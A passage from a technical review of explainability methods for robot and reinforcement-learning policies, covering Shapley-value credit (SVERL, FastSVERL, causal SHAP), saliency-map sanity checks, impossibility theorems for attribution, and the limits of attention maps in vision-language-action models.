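The marginal scores describe which readings the controller uses. It never uses brightness, so repainting the floor would not change the robot's speed. The conditional scores describe which readings carry information about the speed, and an observer who saw only the brightness reading could predict the speed perfectly. Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms. Nullity doesn't require a score of zero for the brightness reading under conditional removal, because the reading changes v in that case.

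KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP package, uses marginal removal. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional removal for two reasons. Marginal removal can combine values that never occur together, such as a bright floor and an empty corridor, and they argue that a policy's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. They also point out that neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree, so marginal removal's guarantee of zero credit for unused inputs rarely matters.

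The first reason matters for robots because their sensors overlap heavily. Mixing the joint angles from one moment with the hand position from another describes an arm that can't exist. But conditional removal is a poor way to find shortcuts, such as that of the car that learned to brake at its own brake light. In recordings of the human driver, the brake light was often lit when pedestrians were in the road. Conditional removal would therefore give the pedestrian some of the credit for braking even if the network used only the light, while marginal removal would give the light all the credit. A developer looking for shortcuts should start with marginal removal, and be wary of the scores when the inputs are strongly linked.

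### Credit for the action, the return and the prediction

The choice of output matters as much as the choice of removal. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, pointed out that earlier researchers had run SHAP on policies and value functions without working out what the scores meant there. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), and its 2025 extension separate three kinds of credit:

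- Behaviour credit divides the probability of the chosen action. If the action is continuous, it divides the policy's average action.
- Outcome credit divides the return, the total reward that the agent goes on to collect. To calculate it, SVERL lets the agent act without some of its inputs in the state to be explained and with all of them everywhere else.
- Prediction credit divides an estimate of the return, such as the output of a value network. The agent's behaviour stays the same, and only the estimate has to do without some inputs.

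The continuous version of behaviour credit, like ISS, assumes a policy that varies slightly around one best movement, so it would not suit the arm that can reach round a bottle on either side.

A small gridworld from the 2023 paper shows how the credits can differ. It has four squares in two rows, and the agent's best move is north in all of them. Each move subtracts 1 point and reaching a goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. On a lower square, the row coordinate y has a prediction credit of −0.5 because it lowers the predicted return from the average of 8.5 to 8. Its outcome credit is 0 because the agent goes north and collects 8 points whether or not it has the coordinate.

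In another of their examples, all three kinds of credit disagree. A vehicle follows road signs that show the direction and distance of its destination. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, so the vehicle turns right. The sign at the second junction points left and shows 2 miles, so the vehicle turns left and arrives. Turning left at the first junction would have led to an equally short route. The table shows v at the first junction.

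| Credit for | Neither input | Direction only | Distance only | Both | Shapley value of each input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: return achieved | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |

The sign made the vehicle turn right, had no effect on the length of the trip, and indicated that the destination was still far away. A report that the sign was "important" would not distinguish between these three facts.

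The problem with the bright floor also appears in this example. The vehicle steers by the arrow and ignores the mileage, yet the mileage gets half the behaviour credit because SVERL uses conditional removal and either reading is enough to tell the two junctions apart.

Confusing the three can hide a safety-critical input. A perfect player of noughts and crosses always draws against another perfect player, so its predicted return is zero on every board. Prediction credit is therefore zero for every square, even when the player must block a row immediately or lose. But outcome credit is highest for the opponent's two squares in that row. A robot that reliably braked for pedestrians could have the same problem if its reward penalised only collisions. Its predicted return would be the same with or without a pedestrian in view, so running SHAP on its value network would give the pedestrian no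 credit.

Outcome credit includes what happens after the action, which seems to suit a closed loop. SVERL's local version removes inputs only in the state being explained, so almost every robot input would have an outcome credit near zero. One wrong move can lose a board game, but a robot that issues 50 commands per second follows each one for only 0.02 seconds and hardly ever returns to exactly the same state. Resetting the speed controller's distance for one command adds 0.1 m/s for 0.02 seconds, which moves the robot an extra 2 millimetres before the correct reading returns. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that removes the inputs in every state. This suits robots better, because a distance reading that stays missing leads to a collision.

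These scores are difficult to combine into a description of a whole policy. Saulières notes that researchers often compute SHAP values for every state in one or more episodes to show how each input affects the policy overall. But Beechey and colleagues prove that behaviour credit, averaged over the states that the agent visits, is exactly zero for every input. In the corridor with the bright floor, the person input has a conditional score of −0.1 when somebody is present and +0.1 when nobody is, and these cancel. Averaging the absolute values of the scores avoids the cancellation, but doesn't show whether the input speeds the robot up or slows it down.

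People can also misread mathematically sound scores and give convincing explanations for the misreading. In 2023 Beechey and colleagues reported that a simulated taxi's y coordinate contributed more to its return than its x coordinate. They reasoned that a taxi without y might try to pick up its passenger in the wrong place and incur a penalty. Two years later they issued a correction saying that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates and that x had the larger score.

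### The cost, and how to reduce it

A policy with n inputs has 2ⁿ sets of inputs, and the exact formula requires v for every one. Eight inputs have 256 sets, which is manageable, but 30 inputs have more than a billion. Beechey and colleagues say that a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states, is at the feasible limit of exact calculation. Dividing a camera image into the 7 × 7 grid that ISS uses would give 49 inputs and 2⁴⁹ sets. At 0.079 seconds per run of π0.5, evaluating each set once would take about 1.4 million years.

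A single evaluation usually isn't enough either. Marginal and conditional removal both average over many recorded states, and outcome credit requires the return after each altered action, which may mean simulating the rest of the task many times.

Most practical methods use only a sample of the sets. One approach draws random orders, adds the inputs one at a time in each order, and averages how much each input changes the action. KernelSHAP draws random sets and chooses scores so that the scores of the inputs in each set C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the action with no inputs. DeepSHAP is a version for neural networks. All of these methods repeat their calculations for every new decision.

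In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, Beechey and Şimşek proposed FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to produce the scores directly. The first network receives a state with some inputs masked and learns to predict the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions in the complete state. Many states look the same once masked, so the network minimises its squared error by predicting the average of the probabilities across those states, which is the v of conditional removal. A second network receives the complete state and learns to output the Shapley values of all inputs. FastSVERL then divides any gap between their sum and the required total equally among the inputs, so that efficiency holds. Outcome credit needs one more network, which estimates the return for any combination of state and missing inputs, so that each combination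 no longer needs its own learning problem.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy of their estimates on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, where they could also compute the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the action probabilities and returns when inputs were missing, and for the final outcome credits. A mean squared error of 0.01 would mean a typical error of 0.1 per score, which could be large compared with one input's credit when eight inputs share the total. The bound therefore doesn't establish that the ranking of minor inputs is reliable.

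Beechey and Şimşek also trained the method on larger versions of the game with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the largest with at least 280 billion states. The first network needed between 1.1 and 1.3 million training updates and the second between 0.71 and 0.78 million, with no upward trend as the game grew. This is good evidence that training remains practical for larger games, but they point out that it isn't evidence of accuracy, because nobody can compute the exact values for games this large and the second network may be reproducing the errors of the first.

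A faster variant omits the first network. To estimate v for a set of inputs during training, it draws one random state that matches those inputs and uses the policy's action probability in that state. Individual draws are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small game, this variant halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training with exact values of v.

The variant depends on finding recorded states that match the known inputs. This is easy in Mastermind, where the same clues recur, but a robot with a continuous distance sensor will rarely record the same reading twice. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that continuous states are an open problem for the whole approach, since recorded experience covers them only sparsely. They also tested only policies that choose from a list of actions, although they expect the method to extend to continuous actions.

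When a robot keeps learning, the explanation networks can fall behind the policy. In the small game, errors rose sharply as the policy improved when the explanation networks received only one or two updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. Once trained, the networks produce all scores in one pass, which could make them fast enough to explain decisions while a robot is moving.

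### Shapley values on a robot arm

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) explains the decisions of a physical robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The arm's policy has eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs three joint movements and a command to open or close the gripper. Remman and colleagues trained the policy in simulation, ran 15 episodes on the real arm, and explained three moments in which the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever.

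They compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020. Causal SHAP uses a third kind of removal, which treats the known inputs as if somebody had set them by hand and lets the missing inputs respond according to a causal order that the user supplies. In the corridor example, if a person's arrival switches on the lights, setting the brightness by hand doesn't produce a person, so the brightness scores 0 and the person −0.2. If people instead come because the floor is bright, each input scores −0.1, even though the controller is the same.

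On the arm, KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the two distances, and causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. During the pull, the distances accounted for over half of KernelSHAP's total for three of the four outputs. Both groups of inputs contain much of the same information about where the hand is. Remman and colleagues attribute the extra credit for the joint angles to their causal order, which put the joint angles before the distances because moving the joints moves the hand.

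They conclude that causal SHAP can agree better with human intuition, since a robot needs the positions of the joints it is moving. Agreement with intuition makes an explanation plausible, but it doesn't show which inputs the network relied on. One of their own results also goes against intuition. At the moment of grasping, causal SHAP gave the lever's current angle the lowest score overall, although that angle should strongly affect how the robot grips the lever. They suspect that its credit moved to inputs earlier in the order.

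The closed loop makes any fixed order questionable. Joint angles determine where the hand is and, through the hand, the lever's angle. But the policy also reads the lever's angle and moves the joints in response, so the lever's angle affects later joint angles. An order that always puts the joints first omits this effect. The software also forced Remman and colleagues to treat the joint angles as a cause of the gripper opening, which they say is not necessarily true. A physical test could help settle the disagreement. Moving the base of the lever while the joints stay still would change the distances but not the joint angles, so the policy's response would show how much it uses the distances.

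*ReShap* (2026) computes Shapley values for every state that a trained policy visits, and also fits decision trees and regressions to the policy's actions. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) applies SHAP to the choice of learning algorithm and its settings, so its scores concern how to train a robot, not why the robot made a particular movement.

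Engineers have also combined SHAP with direct tests in industrial control. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to run air compressors. In simulation, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. They found with SHAP that the system pressure and the demand forecast influenced its decisions most, while readings from individual compressors mattered less. These inputs are linked, because the compressors produce the pressure, so the ranking may depend on how SHAP removes them. They also gave the policy hand-built situations, such as different pressures combined with rising forecast demand, and looked at when it switched compressors on. These tests don't depend on a removal rule, so an engineer can use them to check whether an input with a high Shapley value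 changes the action.

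## When do saliency maps mislead?

A heatmap over a robot's camera image can mislead in two ways. It may hardly depend on the network, so that almost any network would produce the same picture. Or it may be accurate, but a person may draw a conclusion that it doesn't support. Researchers have demonstrated both problems, mostly on image classifiers and game-playing agents, and have also proved limits on what some attribution scores can reveal.

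### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by replacing a network's trained weights, which store what it has learned, with random numbers and computing the maps again. If a map barely changes, it can't depend on anything the network learned. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the image, comparing the new map with the original at each stage.

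Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed because its outlines stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. It produces these crisp, attractive outlines by computing a gradient but setting negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the outlines by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

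In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled set, which is possible only by memorising it. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if its shape explained the label.

The outlines in a saliency map come from the way convolutional networks process images. Each unit in a convolutional layer switches on or off depending on the contents of a small patch. In a uniform area all the units are in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge the states differ, so the gradient changes there, even if the filters are random. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures. Grippers, cups and tables all have sharp edges, so a map that outlines them would look sensible for almost any robot policy.

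Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the image and the reference input, so parts of the image itself appear in the map. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, which a heatmap of absolute values would not show.

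The speed controller shows why a map has to depend on the network. If we change the 0.8 in its formula to 0, the robot ignores people, and the person's Shapley value at d = 1 and p = 1 changes from −0.6 to 0. A method that only outlined the person would give the same map for both controllers, so a developer could not use it to find the dangerous one.

Some maps of robot policies are certain to fail part of this check because they don't depend on the network's later layers. *Revisiting Distribution Matching for State-to-Vision Policy Distillation in Laparoscopic Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains a simulated surgical robot whose network has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. To show which visual cues the policy relies on, the paper displays the output of the last convolutional layer, which is strongest on the gripper and the target object. The fully connected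 layers then turn those features into a movement, so scrambling those layers would ruin the policy but leave the map unchanged. The map shows what the convolutional layers respond to, which may differ from what the policy uses.

### What passing the check is worth

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the check with eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to scrambled weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method can pass just because its maps are noisy. The check measures how similar the maps are before and after scrambling, and two maps of pure random noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be, so noise gets an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks look a lot like noise, which may be partly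 why they pass.

Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after a network's later layers are scrambled. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so the lake should remain blank on the map. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of such a network, its outputs remained clearly correlated with the original ones. Transformers have skip connections around every layer, so this problem would also affect checks on VLAs.

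When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the classifier, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients. This may be because most classifiers depend on the main object in a photograph, so an outline of that object is likely to mark the right regions whatever the network. The outline would mark the wrong regions for a policy that relies on a shortcut, which is when a developer most needs the map.

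The check is still useful for rejecting methods if the comparison keeps the signs, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity of its maps after scrambling to indicate that they highlight what the model uses, although noise would also have low similarity.

Testing whether a map stays stable has the opposite weakness, because a fixed picture that ignored both the scene and the policy would get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues added noise to the background of robot images and compared the maps before and after. With 1 meaning identical, ISS scored 0.995, attention maps 0.959, and maps showing the size of the network's internal values 0.999.

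### From a bright region to a claim about behaviour

Even a faithful map needs interpretation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied how researchers interpret saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents. They reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents playing Atari games, 46 claims in total. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with any further experiment.

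Some of the claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims: a set of concepts is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For a robot, the claim might be that the red cup is salient, so the policy has learned to find its target by colour and will reach for whatever is red. Putting a red bowl beside a blue cup would test this.

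The test has to change the situation and not only the picture. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | What it alters | Example with a robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distortion | Pixels only | Blur the cup in the camera image |
| Semantics-preserving | The situation, but not the concept under test | Move the cup to another part of the table |
| Fat-hand | The situation and the concept under test, often by accident | Swap the cup for one with a different colour and shape |

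Most saliency methods only distort pixels. Atrey and colleagues instead edited the state of the game, using a version of the Atari games called Toybox, and then computed saliency maps of the edited scenes. They used three kinds of map, based on gradients, blurring and hiding whole objects, and tested three hypotheses.

The first concerned Breakout, where a player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Agents are known for digging a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel, but it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. Saliency at the tunnel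 therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position. However, the experiment did not measure whether the agent sent the ball through the moved tunnel, so the agent may still have been aiming at it.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent had memorised a route and used the score to keep track of its place. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the unaltered game. For the maps made by hiding objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was weak, between 0.041 and 0.274. The paper's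 text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, while its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

The lost reward shows that the agent did use the score, so the maps correctly highlighted it. But they did not show how the agent used it or how badly it would play without it. A correct map can also stay constant while behaviour changes, as the speed controller's gradient showed.

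The third hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer and further away and found almost no effect on the object-hiding maps, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039. In the blurring maps, all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were near during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship disappeared for four of them and was very weak for the fifth (−0.126). Someone watching the maps during play could easily have mistaken the correlation for a causal effect of distance.

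### Images the robot never meets

Some saliency methods blur part of the robot's camera image and check whether its action changes. Because the scene itself stays the same, the result is an image that the scene could not have produced. The training data contain no such images, so training did not determine how the network should respond to them. If blurring a cup in the image changes the action, the policy may rely on the cup, or it may be reacting to the blur.

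Robots make this harder because their sensors overlap. If a method paints the gripper out of the front camera's image while the wrist camera still shows it, a large change in the action might come from the contradiction between the two images rather than the loss of the gripper.

One alternative is to change the facts of the situation and let the camera or simulator produce the image. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) do this in *STACHE* for agents in two small grid worlds, altering facts such as the position of a taxi or its passenger, though they acknowledge that some of the resulting states could never arise in normal operation. With a physical robot, moving a real object always gives a real image. Chavan and colleagues used this kind of test when they placed look-alike objects near the target. It takes much more time than blurring, because somebody has to rearrange the table for every trial.

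### The choice of reference input

The choice of reference input affects the map even when the method works as intended. Many researchers who use integrated gradients choose a black image as the reference. A black pixel then scores zero because it equals its reference value, however the network uses it. If a robot has a black gripper, the map would leave the gripper blank even if the policy relied on it heavily. A white reference would make the gripper show up on the map but leave white objects blank.

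The same thing happens with the speed controller. Suppose the robot works in a busy warehouse, so a developer uses p = 1 as the normal condition for the reference and keeps d = 2. The reference speed is then 0.2 m/s. At d = 1 and p = 1, the robot moves 0.1 m/s slower than the reference. All of that slowdown is attributed to the obstacle, and the person scores zero. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader who didn't know the reference might conclude that the robot ignores people.

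Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, compared two reference inputs for integrated gradients on tabular data. Setting every feature to its minimum generally gave more useful scores than setting each to its average, but both were often close to random guessing. They add that choosing a suitable reference for a task in advance requires knowing a lot about the data and the model.

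### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The main result of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, also called efficiency, is the axiom that the scores add up to the full difference from the reference output. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

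The theorem also assumes that the reference lies outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

Three versions of the speed controller show how the proof works. In each case, nobody is present, the obstacle is 1 metre away and the reference distance is 2 metres. Controller A is the original. Controller B follows 1 − d/2 up to 1.2 metres, then rises linearly to full speed at 2 metres. Controller C matches A up to 1.2 metres, then slows gradually to 0.5 m/s.

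| Controller | Speed at 0.9 m | Speed at 1 m | Speed at 1.1 m | Speed at 2 m (reference) | Distance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 |

A and B have the same score, but A slows down as it approaches the obstacle, while B speeds up until it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. A and C behave identically near 1 metre, but C's score is zero. The score depends on the speed at the reference distance, which is unrelated to how the robot responds to a small change in its current distance.

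Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. Suppose a user wants to decide from the score whether the speed rises or falls with distance. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting one behaviour, and specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the other. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

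when both have to hold for every model in the class. A coin toss achieves equality, so the score guarantees nothing better than a coin toss.

This is a worst-case result. Training would rarely produce anything like controller B, and scores might be informative about the networks that people do train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five data tables and three image collections. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people who explain robots usually ask about whole objects. The experiments therefore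 do not show that scores for larger regions are equally uninformative.

The theorem still allows several options. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient gives the right answer by definition. All the common methods also work if the model is linear. A developer can always run the policy on the inputs in question, and running the three controllers at 0.9 and 1.1 metres shows that B is dangerous.

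Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this direct approach needs. Suppose the output never changes faster than L per unit of input, the user cares about inputs within a range δ, and a change in output smaller than ε doesn't matter. Testing n random values then detects a sensitive feature with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raises a false alarm. The formula works because the output can't jump, so any important change extends over part of the range, where some random value will eventually fall. In their example, which covers ten pixels of a possible watermark, about 20,000 runs give a detection rate above 90%. At 0.079 seconds per run, π0.5 would need 26 minutes to answer that one question about one scene. The cost also grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together.

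Masking methods such as ISS are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE, the method that ISS adapts, among those that often work better in practice, but they note that nobody has proved when such methods can be trusted.

### When methods disagree, and when they agree

Different methods often produce different maps of the same decision, which does not necessarily mean that one is wrong. The speed controller's Shapley values differed from the scores for resetting one input at a time, but both were correct because they measured different things. With a large network, it is hard to tell whether maps differ for this reason or because one method is in error.

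*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* compares ISS with integrated gradients on four navigation policies. The researchers hand-marked the image regions that mattered at 200 decision points, then calculated how much of each map's brightest area fell inside those regions. For the brightest 1% of pixels, ISS scored between 0.48 and 0.66 and integrated gradients between 0.42 and 0.52. For the brightest half of pixels, the two methods scored about the same. A third method, which links image regions to the words the model generates, located stairs and doors well but gave diffuse maps for "move forward", since no object in the image corresponds to that phrase.

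These scores measure plausibility. If a policy relies on a shortcut, a faithful map will fall outside the human marks and score badly. The paper also uses these marks to judge the policies, and concludes that the policies are about as sensitive to irrelevant cues as to relevant ones. That conclusion is sound only if the maps are faithful, which agreement with the human marks can't establish.

Agreement between attribution methods isn't strong evidence that they are correct either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model, and then altered each feature to measure its real effect. For a small neural network that read these features, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80.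 Their correlation with the size of the measured effects was at most 0.28, and they did not predict the direction of the effects. The methods are mathematically related, so they can share the same errors.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. The attribution methods identified the affected features fairly well when the edit added an emotional phrase, but hardly better than chance when it removed an emotional word. If the same holds for robots, a saliency map would be a poor guide to a decision that depended on something missing, such as stopping because a floor marking was no longer visible. But a language model's internal features are very different from a robot's camera image, so someone would have to test this on a robot.

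### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues call saliency maps an exploratory tool that can suggest what to test, and they do not recommend abandoning them. In their Amidar experiment, for example, few people would have thought to alter the displayed score if the maps had not highlighted it.

For the three tested claims in their survey, researchers used visualisations to decide what to test, then drew their evidence from the agent's behaviour. Annasamy and Sycara's visualisations suggested that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions from training. They put an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, where their agent preferred to shoot from the far left, they inverted the triangular formation of enemy ships. The agent repeated its old strategy and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues examined images linked to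 each of a Seaquest agent's actions and saw low oxygen in all of them, although the only sensible response is to surface. When they ran the agent, it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions.

Maps can also improve a robot's training. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, trained imitation policies on images blended with unrelated pictures, using a gradient-based map to protect the regions that mattered most to the image encoder. When they added distractors or changed the background, success in simulation fell by 0.60 for policies trained with ordinary cropping, 0.24 with every pixel blended equally and 0.14 with the maps. On a physical robot, the drops were 0.71, 0.18 and 0.05.

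The comparison with equal blending shows that the maps contain useful information, which is stronger evidence than a heatmap that looks right. But a map that only outlined the gripper and the objects might have helped as much, so this doesn't show that the maps explain individual actions. In one variant, the researchers left the important regions untouched and often replaced everything else. The drop was then only 0.06 with distractors but 0.55 with new backgrounds, compared with 0.21 for equal blending. *ActGaze* (2026) instead alters parts of the image, measures the effect on the action, and uses the results to train a VLA on where to look.

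### From Atari to robots

The findings that follow from mathematics apply directly to robots. A black reference hides black objects in any image, convolutional layers respond to edges in any scene, and the impossibility theorems cover any sufficiently flexible network, including one that controls a robot arm.

The Atari results are less certain to transfer to robots. Atrey and colleagues tested one type of agent, with a small convolutional network, in two deterministic games, where an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves. Memorisation is less useful to a physical robot, which never meets exactly the same scene twice. A VLA has also learned about many objects before it is trained on demonstrations, so it may be more likely to recognise a cup wherever the cup is. But imitation training encourages a policy to use cues that happen to accompany the right action, and a robot's camera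 image contains many more of them than an Atari screen. Chavan and colleagues' robots had low success rates among look-alike objects, which shows that such mistakes occur.

The experimental method applies to robots better than the numerical results do. A developer who sees a bright region can write down the behaviour it seems to imply, rearrange the scene and count how often the robot behaves that way. Atrey and colleagues expect their approach to work for other systems that act on images, but warn against repeated changes when the agent has a memory, because earlier changes can influence later actions. Some robot policies use past images, so the developer should restart the task after each change.

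## Does an attention map show what the policy used?

A transformer computes attention weights every time it produces an action, so a developer can draw them over the camera image without rerunning the policy, calculating gradients or choosing a reference input. Attention maps therefore need the least extra computation of any heatmap available for a VLA. The weights are part of the network's actual computation, but they describe only one step in each layer. A large weight at that step may have little effect on the action, so the map may not show what the robot used.

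### From the formula to a heatmap

A transformer represents each image patch, word and action as a token, which is a list of numbers that every layer updates. An attention layer derives three further lists from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then computes

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the length of the query. The attention weight aᵢⱼ is large when the query of token i matches the key of token j, and the weights for each i sum to 1. The output oᵢ mixes the values in those proportions, and the layer adds the result to token i. Every layer runs several of these calculations side by side, and each one is called a head.

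An attention map of a robot's action uses the weights for which an action token supplies the query. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, examined these weights in a version of π0.5 that predicts chunks of 50 actions. Each head produces a table with 50 rows and about 1,000 columns: 768 for image tokens, 200 for language tokens and the rest for actions. π0.5 computes actions with 18 layers and refines each chunk in ten steps, so each chunk produces 180 tables for every head in a layer. A heatmap combines these tables into one picture, and how it combines them can change which part of the image is brightest.

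Suppose a layer has two heads and the image has three patches.

| | Cup | Gripper | Wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Average of the heads | 0.325 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Maximum over the heads | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Three correct summaries of the same layer highlight different parts of the scene. Averaging across the heads makes the gripper brightest, taking the maximum makes the cup brightest, and the second head alone would highlight the wall.

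An attention map also depends on the choice of query. OpenVLA produces seven action tokens, and averaging over them can hide a region that matters only to the gripper command. Averaging loses less in π0.5, where Wang and colleagues found that all the actions in a chunk attend to the same image and language tokens with nearly identical weights. But a map that is the same for the first and the fortieth action can't explain why the two actions differ. Some researchers instead use a word from the instruction as the query. The map for "cup" may show where the network matches the word to the image rather than what drove the arm.

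Attention maps also differ by layer. Maps from the image encoder, such as those that ISS outscored, don't depend on the instruction. Later layers can draw on both the image and the instruction, but some matter more than others. When *VLA-Trace* blocked the action tokens' attention to the image at the most vulnerable depth of π0.5, success on a set of long tasks fell to 4%. Blocking it at other depths reduced success less. A map from the wrong layer would leave out the attention that the policy needed most.

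Finally, the developer projects the weights onto the image. OpenVLA divides its image into a 16 × 16 grid, and stretching that grid to full size gives smooth outlines that look more precise than the data. Plotting software also usually scales the colours so that the largest weight is the brightest, so a patch with 2% of the attention in one map can look the same as a patch with 60% in another.

### A large weight on a small value

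The map shows the attention weight aᵢⱼ, but the layer passes on the weight multiplied by the value vector, aᵢⱼvⱼ. Suppose a neural version of the speed controller gives a patch of wall a weight of 0.9 and a person a weight of 0.1. If the wall's value vector has length 0.1 and the person's has length 5, the wall contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the person one of length 0.5. The wall would dominate the heatmap, although the person's contribution to the output is more than five times as large.

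Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector corrects this error, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed for language models in 2020. But the length still doesn't determine the effect on the action. Later layers may be sensitive to some directions in the vector and not others, so a long contribution could change the gripper command but not the speed. Two long contributions can also cancel each other out.

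Large weights on small values are common because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token contains useful information. Trained networks often place the excess weight on a token that carries little information, called an attention sink. Researchers first described sinks in large language models, where the opening tokens of a text receive far more attention than their content justifies. Wang and colleagues found a similar concentration on the first language token in π0.5, in all layers and at all refinement steps.

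A heatmap over the image doesn't show a sink among the words. If the sink takes 0.7 of the weight and the whole image takes 0.2, the colour scale still stretches that 0.2 to full brightness. Sinks can also lie in the image. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kang and colleagues in which vision-language models often gave high weights to eye-catching patches unrelated to the question.

### Tokens that already contain other tokens

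In later layers, the token for an image patch also carries information from other tokens, which earlier attention layers added. Suppose that in one layer the wall token puts 0.8 of its attention weight on the person token and 0.2 on itself. In the next layer, the action token puts 0.9 on the wall token and 0.1 on the person token. The second layer's map highlights the wall, but much of the information the action token gets from the wall token came from the person.

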